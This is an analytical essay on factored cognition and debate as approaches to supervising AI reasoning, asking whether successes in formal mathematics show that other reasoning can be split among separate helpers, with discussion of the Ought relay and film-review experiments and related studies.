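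Engineers meet the same problem in milder form. In the discussion with Wentworth, one engineer described teams of ten who constantly had to explain things to each other, because a problem with a laser was sometimes best solved by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by noticing that the customer's real requirements were different. Nobody had listed the algorithm among the things the laser depended on until someone who understood both saw that it mattered.

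Debate handles exceptions better than a tree of helpers does, because it gives someone a reason to look for them. In the debate about Alaska and Bali, each reply about the passport is an exception to the one before. A debater who knows about Harry's naturalisation will certainly bring it up. But a mathematical debate can end at a single inference whose validity doesn't depend on anything the debaters left out. When the vacation debate ends at the expedited service, the judge has to assume that there was no good reply. If Alice merely ran out of turns, or didn't know that the passport office was on strike, the judge has reached the wrong conclusion from correct statements.

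### How errors accumulate

Even when helpers are very good, an argument of modest length can be more likely to be wrong than right. If an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and helpers get each step right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that the whole argument is right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, assuming their mistakes are independent.

If a program detects every bad step and sends it back, the helpers will need about 101 attempts on average instead of 100, and the finished argument will be correct. The checker makes even more difference when the helpers are poor. If they get only half the steps right, the chance of a correct argument without a checker is less than one in 10³⁰. With a checker, they need about 200 attempts. This helps to explain how dozens of fallible AI agents could complete the Fermat proof. The contributors also needn't be honest, because the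 checker rejects deliberately false steps as well as accidental ones.

The checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose it accepts every good step but misses one bad step in ten. About one accepted step in a thousand will be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right rises to about 90 per cent. This is probably the most hopeful calculation for people who want to use decomposition outside mathematics, since a careful human reviewer might manage something similar. But it relies heavily on mistakes being independent. If the reviewer misunderstands a step in the same way as the helper did, the step will pass however often they go over it. A proof assistant applies fixed rules that don't depend on what seemed plausible to the helper.

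A good objection to the whole calculation is that it fits proofs better than it fits most other reasoning. A proof with one false step may prove nothing. But if a city estimates the cost of a tram line by averaging ten similar projects, and one of the figures is 30 per cent too high, the average is only about 3 per cent too high. A historian who has six independent reasons to think that a letter is a forgery can still make the case if one of them fails. So a mechanical checker is partly a remedy for a weakness of long deductions, and arguments that rest on several supports need it less. But someone still has to judge how much support is left when one reason fails, and whether the reasons were independent.

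### Choosing what is easy to score

Researchers test decomposition on mathematics partly because they can generate as many problems as they like and mark the answers with a program. But problems with those properties are also likely to have exact parts and a known rule for combining them. If researchers looked mostly where decomposition was likely to work, their successes would be weaker evidence than they seem that other reasoning can be broken into parts.

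Early experiments by EleutherAI show how this happens. The researchers asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that was bad at arithmetic, to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, in which the innermost bracket has to come first. They chose these expressions because they were easy to generate and mark, and because they "give naturally to stepwise decomposition". On the simplest ones, GPT-3 was right 15 per cent of the time when it had to answer at once, and 66 per cent when it wrote out the steps. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 1.6 and 17 per cent. To check that the steps themselves were responsible, the researchers also padded the direct questions with blank space to give the model as much room for computation as it had when writing out the steps, but this made its results slightly worse.

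Decomposition helped a great deal, but accuracy fell quickly as the expressions grew because, as in the last calculation, one wrong step spoiled the result. In a second experiment, the model had to split the task itself by working out which values of one function it needed to calculate another. Its accuracy at the first level was 22 per cent, against 2.8 per cent for direct answers. At the third level it was only 0.9 per cent.

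The researchers then tried word problems with five possible answers, so guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-3 scored between 21 and 22.5 per cent, whether or not it had seen worked solutions. EleutherAI suggested that the data were messy, but also that getting from the words to the right calculation took large conceptual leaps, and that no single procedure solved every problem. Today's models solve such problems easily, so the scores are only of historical interest. The contrast with the first two experiments is still instructive, because the word problems were also mathematics but had no rule that determined the split in advance. Those two experiments alone would have made decomposition look much more promising.

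A much larger study, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the habit has persisted. The researchers had a language model classify 1,598 papers on reasoning in such models. Of these, 60 per cent dealt at least partly with splitting problems and combining the answers, while 16 per cent dealt with whether a model knows the limits of its own knowledge. They also collected about 170,000 written chains of reasoning from 16 text models, which all answered the same 10,612 questions. About 6,300 of the questions were algorithmic. The main source of questions had no real dilemmas because it concentrated on answers that can be verified, so the researchers had to make 290 themselves from disputed claims in medicine and geopolitics.

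Kargupta and colleagues searched each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards from the goal or seeing the problem in a new way. They compared well-structured problems, which have clear goals and known methods, with ill-structured ones such as design tasks and dilemmas. On the ill-structured problems, the models used a narrower range of elements and mostly reasoned forwards, one step after another. Yet these were the problems on which using a wide range was associated with success. When diagnosing a fault, for example, the models most often started on a solution straight away, but in successful traces they tended to begin by working out which facts mattered and what kind of problem it was.

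If this is right, it supports the objection. The models already split problems up and put the answers together, so a lack of decomposition didn't hold them back. The better traces on ill-structured problems differed from the others in that the solver also reorganised the problem or changed approach. That is hard for a helper who has received one piece of the problem in somebody else's wording. But the study didn't test separate helpers. Each trace came from one model that had the whole question, and the finding is a correlation.

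The way the study measured success is also a problem. Where a question had no verifiable answer, one language model marked the response against an answer from another, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores on the dilemmas ran from about 3 per cent for one model to 99 per cent for another, which raises doubts about what the marks measured. Kargupta and colleagues then prompted models to follow the patterns they had found in successful traces. This raised scores by an average of 21 per cent on dilemmas and hardly at all on algorithmic problems. On design problems every model fell to zero, and the researchers left those results out of the averages. This looks more like a fault in the prompts or the marking than a result of how design problems work. Either way, the study has no usable result for the problems that most resemble planning a transit system.

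Answers to fuzzy tasks are hard to mark, which keeps researchers away from such tasks and weakens the results of those who try them. It is therefore hard to tell whether decomposition works on fuzzy tasks, but none of this is evidence that it fails.

### Exactness as an achievement

A defender of mathematics as evidence can answer that mathematicians had to work to give their subject these properties. Making it exact took a long time and a lot of trouble, and most mathematicians still don't work in a way that a computer could check. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a published proof is a message to other mathematicians, who come to trust a theorem as they read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. In 1994 the leading geometer William Thurston similarly thought that mathematics was reliable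 mainly because people thought hard and critically about its ideas, and that much of a field's knowledge is in the minds of the people who work in it.

Even the form of a mathematical argument can be open to interpretation. Aberdein (2005), in *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, applied Toulmin's scheme of data and warrants to proofs and found that one proof can be set out in fundamentally different ways. So the contrast between the single fixed structure of a proof and the untidy arguments of lawyers and politicians is partly a contrast between finished formal texts and less formal arguments, including most of those mathematicians write.

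The history of calculus has a good example of how mathematicians make a rule exact. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that if infinitely many continuous functions (roughly, functions whose graphs have no jumps) add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is also continuous. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the theorem had exceptions. Mathematicians then had a rule whose exceptions hadn't been spelled out, much like the rule that people born in Bermuda are presumably British. They took about two more decades to find the extra condition that rules out the exceptions, now called uniform convergence. With that condition among the premises, the theorem always holds, and a student can use it today without knowing about the exceptions Abel found.

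The argument that exactness is an achievement is a good reply to anyone who thinks mathematics is exact by nature and everything else is vague by nature, but it is less helpful as a defence of decomposition. If working mathematicians rely on colleagues who know the field, then ordinary mathematical practice is evidence of what well-informed people can do when they talk to each other a lot, and Ought's contributors are not in that position. The evidence for separate helpers comes from formal proofs, so a defender who uses this argument needs some reason to think people could achieve the same exactness elsewhere.

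Wentworth's examples of successful division in the real world, production lines and markets in interchangeable goods, depend on a great deal of earlier work on standards. A factory can buy bolts from a stranger because somebody has fixed the diameter and the thread. The speed limit in Toulmin's example is a similar standard for a question of policy. It replaces the fuzzy question of whether a person is driving dangerously with a crisp one that two policemen with a stopwatch can settle, whether they drove at more than 30 miles an hour. As a result, a careful driver on an empty road at dawn can break the law, while somebody who passes a school in thick fog at 29 stays within the limit. A legislature may reasonably accept that flaw in order to have a rule that is clear and easy to enforce, but it would be odd to say that the speed limit had answered the question of who is driving dangerously.

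In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the members of a shared house were spending hours every week negotiating rules, such as whether they could order takeaway food if they then put it in the oven for twenty minutes. They replaced the rules with a system in which each person could do as they liked, but had to work out the risk of infection and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They set the price by combining the value each of them put on their own life with the harm an infection would probably do. After that, anyone could decide alone whether a walk with a friend was worth the price, and the arguments largely stopped.

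This is about as close as a household is likely to get to an exact statement, and it made independent decisions possible, as exact statements do in mathematics. But it required a few people who trusted each other to put a price on their lives. The price also deterred poor housemates more than rich ones, and it did not account for people outside the house who might catch the disease. The members could accept these flaws because they could meet again and change the price. A city of a million people would find it much harder to agree on a price, and the people it left out would have good reason to object.

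Mathematicians can narrow a question in a way that city planners can't. When Cauchy's theorem turned out to have exceptions, mathematicians could restrict it to the cases where it held without making anyone worse off. If a formula for comparing transit systems works well only for people who live near the centre, planners can't fix it by restricting the question to those people, because the city still has to decide what to build, and that decision also affects the outer districts.

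People who do make such a question exact may also find that they don't believe the answer. Kargupta and colleagues asked 18 volunteers to think aloud about some of the study's problems, and one volunteer had to propose a reform of American health care that met three goals. The volunteer found a page describing four kinds of health system, ranked the four on each goal, and decided to choose the one with the best ranks overall. Each ranking was a small, separate task, and a known rule combined them. The volunteer said "So this surprises me a bit" when the winner was the system in which patients pay their doctors out of pocket.

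Mathematicians get surprising results too, and they usually check the proof again, but if every step holds up, they have to accept the theorem. Even if all the rankings and the addition were correct, the volunteer could reasonably have rejected the result and concluded that adding up ranks is a poor way to choose a health system. But to notice this, the volunteer needed some view of how good the four systems were as a whole. A helper who had ranked them on a single goal would have had no reason to be surprised.

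## Mathematics as a best case and as a lower bound

People who want to rely on decomposition can concede nearly all of this. Mathematicians have exact statements, lists of dependencies and a program that catches mistakes, all of which city planners lack. But success with proofs may still tell us something about planning a city. There are at least three ways to argue that it does, and people easily confuse them because they all start from the claim that decomposition works in mathematics.

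One view is that mathematics is the best case, the subject where decomposition is most likely to work, so failure there would have counted against it everywhere. Another is that mathematics gives a lower bound, since at least mathematical reasoning can be broken into parts, whatever we find out about other subjects. One could also argue that mathematics is a demanding case, because a single bad step can ruin a proof, so a method that copes with proofs should cope with more forgiving subjects.

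### A test that decomposition had to pass

On the best-case view, mathematics is the easiest subject in which to break reasoning into parts. If a method for doing this fails in mathematics, nobody needs to try it on harder subjects. If it works, that is some evidence for the method, since many bad ones would have failed, but it may still fail on harder subjects.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have set it out in print. Its main premise comes from Wentworth, who is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. Anyone who agrees with that ranking should have been ready to give up on decomposition if it had failed with proofs.

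Made-up numbers can illustrate how much we can learn from a test like this. Suppose that, before any of the large formalizations, somebody thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that reasoning in general decomposes, a 40 per cent chance that only formal reasoning does, and a 30 per cent chance that no deep reasoning does. They put the chance of success in mathematics under these hypotheses at 95, 90 and 10 per cent respectively. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the chance of the observed result if that hypothesis is true. After a success, the three products are 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Dividing each by their total, 0.675, gives the new probabilities.

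| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of success in mathematics | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in general decomposes | 30% | 95% | 42% | 5% |
| Only formal reasoning decomposes | 40% | 90% | 53% | 12% |
| No deep reasoning decomposes | 30% | 10% | 4% | 83% |

A failure would have been strong evidence against the general hypothesis. The success nearly rules out the view that no deep reasoning can be broken into parts, but it barely changes the odds between the other two views, which were 3 to 4 before the success and are 19 to 24 after it.

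Readers may prefer other numbers, but this part of the result is hard to avoid because it depends only on the ratio of 95 to 90. The success would strongly favour the general hypothesis only if it surprised people who believe that only formal reasoning decomposes, and those people would already expect formal reasoning to decompose.

More successes of the same kind don't help much either. Once agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, people on both sides had good reason to expect the same of the classification of finite simple groups. A success outside mathematics would tell us more. Suppose the chance that a tree of separate helpers would design a good transit system is 70 per cent if reasoning in general decomposes, 10 per cent if only formal reasoning does, and 5 per cent if no deep reasoning does. If the helpers succeeded, the probability of the general hypothesis would rise from 42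 to about 84 per cent.

### The bridges of Königsberg

The lower-bound argument only has to refute the view that no deep reasoning can be broken into parts, and the success has already reduced the probability of that view to 4 per cent. The reader who questioned Wentworth comes closest to making this argument.

The bound also covers any question that somebody can turn into mathematics. In the eighteenth century, people in Königsberg wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who reaches a piece of land by one bridge has to leave it by another, so only the pieces where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. Four helpers could each count the bridges at one of the city's four pieces of land without knowing about the walk. They would get 5, 3, 3 and 3, and since more than two of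 these numbers are odd, the walk is impossible.

The helpers did the counting, but Euler had to see that counting would settle the question. The class of questions that reduce to mathematics is therefore less useful than it sounds, because somebody must first find the reduction and make sure it fits the real question. Nobody has such a reduction for whether the city should build an eighth bridge.

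A lower bound may be enough for a company that wants AI systems to write proofs, or programs that come with proofs. But someone who wants to supervise all the work of a very capable AI system also needs to know about the reasoning above the bound, and the bound doesn't help with that.

### Chains and cables

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce complained that modern philosophers had followed Descartes in relying on a single line of inference. He wanted them to imitate the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of their arguments. He thought reasoning should be like a cable rather than a chain that is "no stronger than its weakest link", because a cable's fibres can be very thin as long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected.

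Suppose an argument has five pieces, each of which is right 70 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. If the pieces form a chain, the argument holds only if all five are right, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If they form a cable, we can treat them as five lines of evidence on a yes-or-no question and go with the majority. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and that all five are right is 0.168. The majority is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time.

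This suggests the argument that mathematics is a demanding case. One mistake may ruin a proof, so if people can divide up proofs, they should find it easier to divide up work that can survive a few mistakes. This argument is also a reconstruction, since Peirce was writing about how philosophers should argue and did not discuss dividing the work among them.

The lower-bound argument is based on how good each piece of work in a subject has to be, while the best-case argument is based on how easy each piece is to define and check. Counting the votes in an election is easy in both respects, since the rules define a valid ballot and a few miscounted ones rarely change the winner. A historian's case that a letter is a forgery has pieces that are harder to define, but the case can still hold if one of them is wrong. The pieces of a proof are exact, but an error in one often invalidates the whole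 proof.

Mathematics is therefore not the easiest case available, and the two arguments are in tension, because the more demanding mathematics is, the weaker the best-case argument becomes. Suppose decomposition had failed with proofs because the helpers got one step in a hundred wrong. It might still have worked for the forged letter, so the failure wouldn't have counted against it everywhere.

The formalizations of 2026 were not a very demanding test, because the proof assistant rejected every bad step. Accumulating errors are a serious threat only to proofs that people check by eye, and even these may not depend on a single chain of steps. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) starts from the same worry about errors accumulating along a chain. But the claims in a proof form a network, and although each path through it gets weaker as it gets longer, the number of paths grows.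 Readers also reason in both directions. They believe a result because it follows from a lemma, and they trust the lemma more because it explains results they already believe. According to the paper, a good balance between the two directions can take a reader from doubt to near certainty quite suddenly, even if the reader is sceptical about every step.

*Accepted proofs* (2023) similarly distinguishes flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct, because the plan was robust, from accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. If mathematicians come to trust ordinary proofs this way, a helper who sees only one claim misses much of the reason for believing it.

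Even where mathematics is demanding, that doesn't favour the general hypothesis, that all reasoning decomposes, over its main rival, that only formal reasoning does. A need for great accuracy makes success less likely under both. Halving both the 95 and the 90 per cent, for example, leaves their ratio unchanged.

Peirce also thought that any complex argument is equivalent to a succession of simple ones, which seems to support decomposition in every field. But he added that some simple arguments are good only as long as we don't know certain other things. The argument about Harry's nationality is one of these.

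### Ramanujan's street

Mathematics can be the best case only if decomposition works there at least as well as elsewhere. That is plausible for checking proofs, but finding proofs provides some of the most troublesome examples for decomposition.

In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who seemed to see the answers to very hard problems immediately. Ramanujan once explained that he knew the answer to a problem should be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. Shah says this doesn't sound very decomposable and seems to take "magic flashes of intuition".

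In the problem, a street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The left-hand sum is x(x − 1)/2, and setting the two sums equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. With y = 2n + 1 and z = 2x, this becomes y² − 2z² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, and mathematicians have long known how to solve such equations with continued fractions. Here the fraction is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), which equals √2. Cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408, and every other fraction, starting with 3/2, is a solution y/z. The solution 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is just too short. The next solution, 577/408, gives 288 houses and x = 204.

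Alex Zhu had raised the difficulty for HCH earlier, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. Zhu accepts that explicit steps are enough to *verify* Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved most of them. But as far as Zhu knows, nobody since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style, so it is doubtful that a tree of people who write everything out could discover them.

A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* makes Ramanujan's flash of insight look less mysterious. An experienced mathematician could spot the Pell equation within a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. The reply also mentions the story in which G. H. Hardy arrives in a taxi numbered 1729, and Ramanujan remarks that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). According to Bruce Berndt, who proved the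 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's notebooks, Ramanujan had written this in one of them before he came to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Ramanujan's gift was beyond analysis, but it does little to support HCH. It attributes the gift to thousands of hours of experience, which a helper can't acquire in fifteen minutes.

### Harth on primitives and subquestions

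Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, doubts that intuition is a separate way of thinking. Most people who read 5 × 8 think of 40 without noticing how they got there, and someone who catches a ball can't inspect how they knew where it would land. Harth calls such steps primitives, because from the thinker's point of view they have no parts. We talk about intuition only when we can't explain the result afterwards. A programmer may have a primitive for 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while most people have to keep doubling, and Ramanujan presumably had one for the puzzle about houses on a street.

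That makes Ramanujan less of an exception, but Harth thinks it is a problem for decomposition. If all thinking ends in steps that nobody can split, a tree of helpers must either rely on the primitives its members already have or help them develop new ones. People usually develop new ones by working through many examples. HCH could start with an expert, and every copy would have the expert's primitives, but it couldn't add much to them.

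Harth then compares the person at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with somebody who thinks about the same problem for a hundred years. Both split the problem into subquestions, as people do even when they choose a Christmas present. But the person with an hour can ask only a few questions, even if the answers are excellent, while the person with a hundred years can ask millions, and each can build on all the earlier answers.

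Harth models this by assuming that each answer increases your progress by a fixed fraction c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If each answer from the tree adds 10 per cent and there is time for 20 questions, progress grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or nearly seven. Someone working alone might get a thousandth as much out of each question, or 0.01 per cent. After 20 questions their progress has barely grown, but after 100,000 it has grown by a factor of about 22,000. Real progress is far less smooth, as Harth says, and nobody has measured c, but the model does reflect that people ask better questions as they understand more.

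Shah's answer to this kind of worry is that the helpers can also ask *how* to think about a question. If the task is to run a company, the first subquestion could be what a chief executive ought to think about, and a big enough tree can put thousands of years of work into that. Harth replies that finding the perfect questions is then about as hard as solving the problem. Someone halfway through would have to ask what to do next and fit everything they have found so far into the message. Harth suspects that finding the decomposition may even be most of the work. When people get stuck, they usually want another angle on the problem, because more answers to the questions they already have wouldn't help.

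This seems right about hard problems, but the difficulty can be partly avoided in mathematics, because a tree can be used to guess. Shah suggests that an enormous tree might be used to try many possible intuitions and keep the ones that work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel similarly suggests that language models could do science by spending twenty years trying random relationships, much as Kepler did with Tycho Brahe's planetary records, as long as there are data to show when one holds.

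Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, objected to Shah that this won't work where the number of possibilities grows exponentially. A trained model can shorten a search that was needlessly long, but not one that has to be long. Guessing also helps only if there is a way to recognise the right guess. A program can check a proof, but a tree that has produced a million plans for a transit system still needs a way to identify a good one.

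Harth concludes that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent. He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would fail to show a tree of people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook when they didn't know the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Before writing the essays he would have said 50 to 60 per cent. The formalizations of 2026 don't bear on this prediction, because the agents knew the subject very well.

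Harth is much more hopeful about debate, and puts the chance that it won't fail for fundamental reasons at about 80 per cent. He lowers this to 60 per cent for an idealised form of debate, because practical problems might stop a real one before the fundamental ones appeared. The judge has to follow arguments but doesn't have to find any subquestions, and Harth thinks following arguments takes a limited set of skills. Part of his evidence is that formal logic builds every proof out of a few basic operations. Here he generalises from proofs to all arguments, which Aristotle and Toulmin warned against.

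If Harth is broadly right, mathematics is a reasonable best case for debate but a rather hard case for HCH. Shah treats it as a hard case too. In Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, he describes Ought as looking for the tasks that seem hardest to decompose. His example is giving the last problem in a differential geometry textbook to a group of people who don't know the subject and have ten minutes each, which is too little time for any of them to read the book. It would be astonishing if they solved it, but hardly anybody would give up on decomposition if they didn't. For the best-case argument to work, success would have to be unsurprising and failure would have to lead people to give up on decomposition.

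### The relay experiment

Ought tried something easier with real people in the autumn of 2018. Shlegeris had suggested a game in which programmers solve a mathematical puzzle in relay, with ten minutes each. His example begins with the cube 41,063,625, or 345³, whose digits can be rearranged to give two other cubes, 384³ and 405³. The players must find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. This is about as clearly defined as a task can be, because a program can sort the digits of each cube and look for five that match, and no expert will dispute the answer.

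Ought's *Progress update* (2018) says the experiment's aim was to see what strategies people would come up with if they didn't have to use a tree of questions and answers. In a relay, each person continues from the previous person's notes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls this iteration, as opposed to the recursion of HCH. So the experiment tested short, separate contributions, but not HCH.

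Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that the players would probably never solve the puzzle about cubes, unless one of them happened to be an expert who could do the whole thing in ten minutes. He thought that explaining your progress to someone else is hard even for two copies of the same person, and expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person working alone. If one person needs five hours, the relay would need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players working ten minutes each. He was more hopeful about puzzles that take one person 45 minutes, although he could imagine the fifth player ignoring the notes and working out the answer alone.

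*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. The puzzles would have taken one player working alone between 20 and 90 minutes. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and the code so far, then handed both to someone who hadn't seen the problem before. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of work.

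This result is less bad than it sounds. Forty-eight hours of work is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per puzzle, so the average puzzle received 72 minutes. Many puzzles got no more time than one person might have needed, and only 25 had more than five players. The players were also new to the game and had no chance to develop good habits. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and say only that the relay was probably less efficient. Goldhaber later added that the puzzles, the teams or the software could have been at fault, and that the results showed little about the larger question.

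The players' experiences are more informative than the score. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the full ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a well-defined job. For one puzzle about primes, that meant writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the puzzle. Some groups started marking which notes were worth reading, and others spent whole turns tidying up.

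A participant told Wentworth that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the puzzle alone. This is close to what Shah had imagined, but it doesn't describe every puzzle. On one called Prize Strings, three players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, thirteen attempts produced an answer wrong by only about a hundred-millionth.

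The relay's poor results are weak evidence against factored cognition, because Shah largely predicted them and still took the hypothesis seriously. When Shlegeris later put the chance that factored cognition would basically work out at 30 to 50 per cent, Shah called that perfectly reasonable. Shah would have been more optimistic about the relay if each player had had 30 minutes, even on harder puzzles.

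The relay is evidence against the idea that well-defined tasks are automatically easy to divide among people. In the longest chain, 41 players worked for nearly seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one, such as 9,876,543,210. Their program had to keep track of which digits had already appeared, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. A program with this mistake misses 9,876,543,210, because its only 9 comes first. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure.

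The players could have used Project Euler to learn that their total was wrong, but not to locate the faulty line, and none of them found it in ten minutes. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could check every part of the proof as well as the whole.

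## Whether part of a problem can be handled without the rest

Anyone who splits a problem among separate helpers assumes that each can do their part without seeing the rest. This assumption is fairly safe in formal mathematics, but people who doubt that mathematics is good evidence expect it to fail elsewhere. In 2020, Ought tested it on film reviews, which aren't built on axioms and often use irony.

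### Film reviews, one step at a time

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought picked Roger Ebert film reviews at random. An Ought employee read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90 per cent confident was true or at least 90 per cent confident was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second person who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

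The judges had not read the review and saw one step at a time, without the rest of the argument. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it. The method accepted a claim only if the judges thought every step likely to hold, just as a proof is accepted only if every step holds.

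Participants made 2,722 judgements on 49 of these trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought compared three versions of each tree. In the first, participants saw only the claim, so they were guessing, and their median judgement was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. In the second, quotations supported the main claim directly. The third, which Ought calls depth 2, put subclaims between the quotations and the main claim and had about four steps per tree.

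At depth 2, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 10/11, or 0.91. Its recall, the share of true claims that it accepted, was 10/24, or 0.42. It got 34 of the 49 claims right, an accuracy of 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

Even these modest figures are too favourable, because Ought chose its rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. It needed a rule because several people judged each step and they often disagreed widely. The rule took very nearly the lowest judgement on each step and required it to be above 23 per cent, so in practice one very doubtful judge could veto a claim. When Ought instead used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent,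 recall was 0.25 and accuracy 0.55, hardly better than rejecting everything.

The version without subclaims reached an accuracy of 0.65 with its own best settings, and Ought could not show that the two versions really differed. So the experiment is some evidence that people who see single steps can tell good arguments from bad ones, but not that splitting an argument further makes this easier, which a supervisor checking a long argument would need.

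### Kids and brats

One of the false claims, slightly simplified, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations may well think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and the rest of the review makes this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one of the activists is a college graduate.

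Ought found many claims that a reader would judge more than 60 per cent likely from a quotation alone, but less than 10 per cent likely after reading the whole review. The person rebutting such a claim could quote only 200 characters from a review that might run to 5,000, and often no passage of that length was enough.

A made-up example shows why one passage may not be enough. At 60 per cent, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the claim. Suppose the review has four separate hints about the activists' ages, each of which halves the odds. A reader who sees all four ends up with odds of 3 to 32, or about 9 per cent. A judge who sees only the best quotation for the claim and one of the hints against it ends up at 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent, and so is close to undecided about a claim that any reader of the review would reject.

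Cleverer judges wouldn't fix this, because even a perfectly rational judge who saw only the words about kids and brats should find the claim likely. The judge goes wrong because they can't see the part about the college graduate, which undermines the claim. Deduction is monotonic, so nothing elsewhere in a proof can make a valid step invalid.

Some of the trouble came from the format. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough, and Ought suggests letting the second person rebut a claim in their own words, with supporting quotations. They could then write that the activists are adults and point to the evidence. That would probably work for the activists, but it depends on somebody having read the whole review. Debate can meet this condition, since the debaters may know everything and only the judge sees a small part. In HCH, if the text is too long for any one person to read, nobody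 can notice that the college graduate matters to the question about the brats.

Judges also made mistakes when they had all the context they needed. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the whole world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, stressed its criticism of Chinese communism, described how politically charged its reception was, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims establishes that the reviewer was glad about the *political statement* in particular, though they all sound like support for it. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A more careful judge could have caught the gap from the subclaims alone, but these judges overlooked it, as people do when they check a proof by eye.

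The method also rejected true claims, and some of these rejections are harder to blame on anyone. One review describes, in a single paragraph, the small indignities that a woman called Ruth suffers, such as sitting in traffic behind a smoking truck or having a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her novel. Anyone who reads the paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, although no single sentence says so. Ought expects larger trees to help with such cases. They might, but a larger tree would begin by splitting the paragraph into parts, which could hide the reviewer's opinion.

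The numbers are weak evidence because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited a small tree, some judges saw several steps of the same tree, and the texts were about a page long. The judges were also people, working before today's language models. A current model might well be a more consistent judge than they were, which would help with the film from China, but it would have the same difficulty with the activists if it saw only the same quotations.

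### A game with exact rules

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team across many kinds of task. The experiments covered 260 configurations of task, model and team on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent, so that a team couldn't score higher just by doing more reasoning.

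In the kind of team most like HCH, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and combines the results, while the other agents deal only with the orchestrator. On a set of questions for an entry-level financial analyst, a single agent succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time and the orchestrated team 63.1 per cent. On PlanCraft, which sets planning problems in the video game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and the orchestrated team 28.2 per cent. A team whose agents worked in isolation, with their results joined together at the end, did worst on PlanCraft, succeeding 17 per cent of the time.

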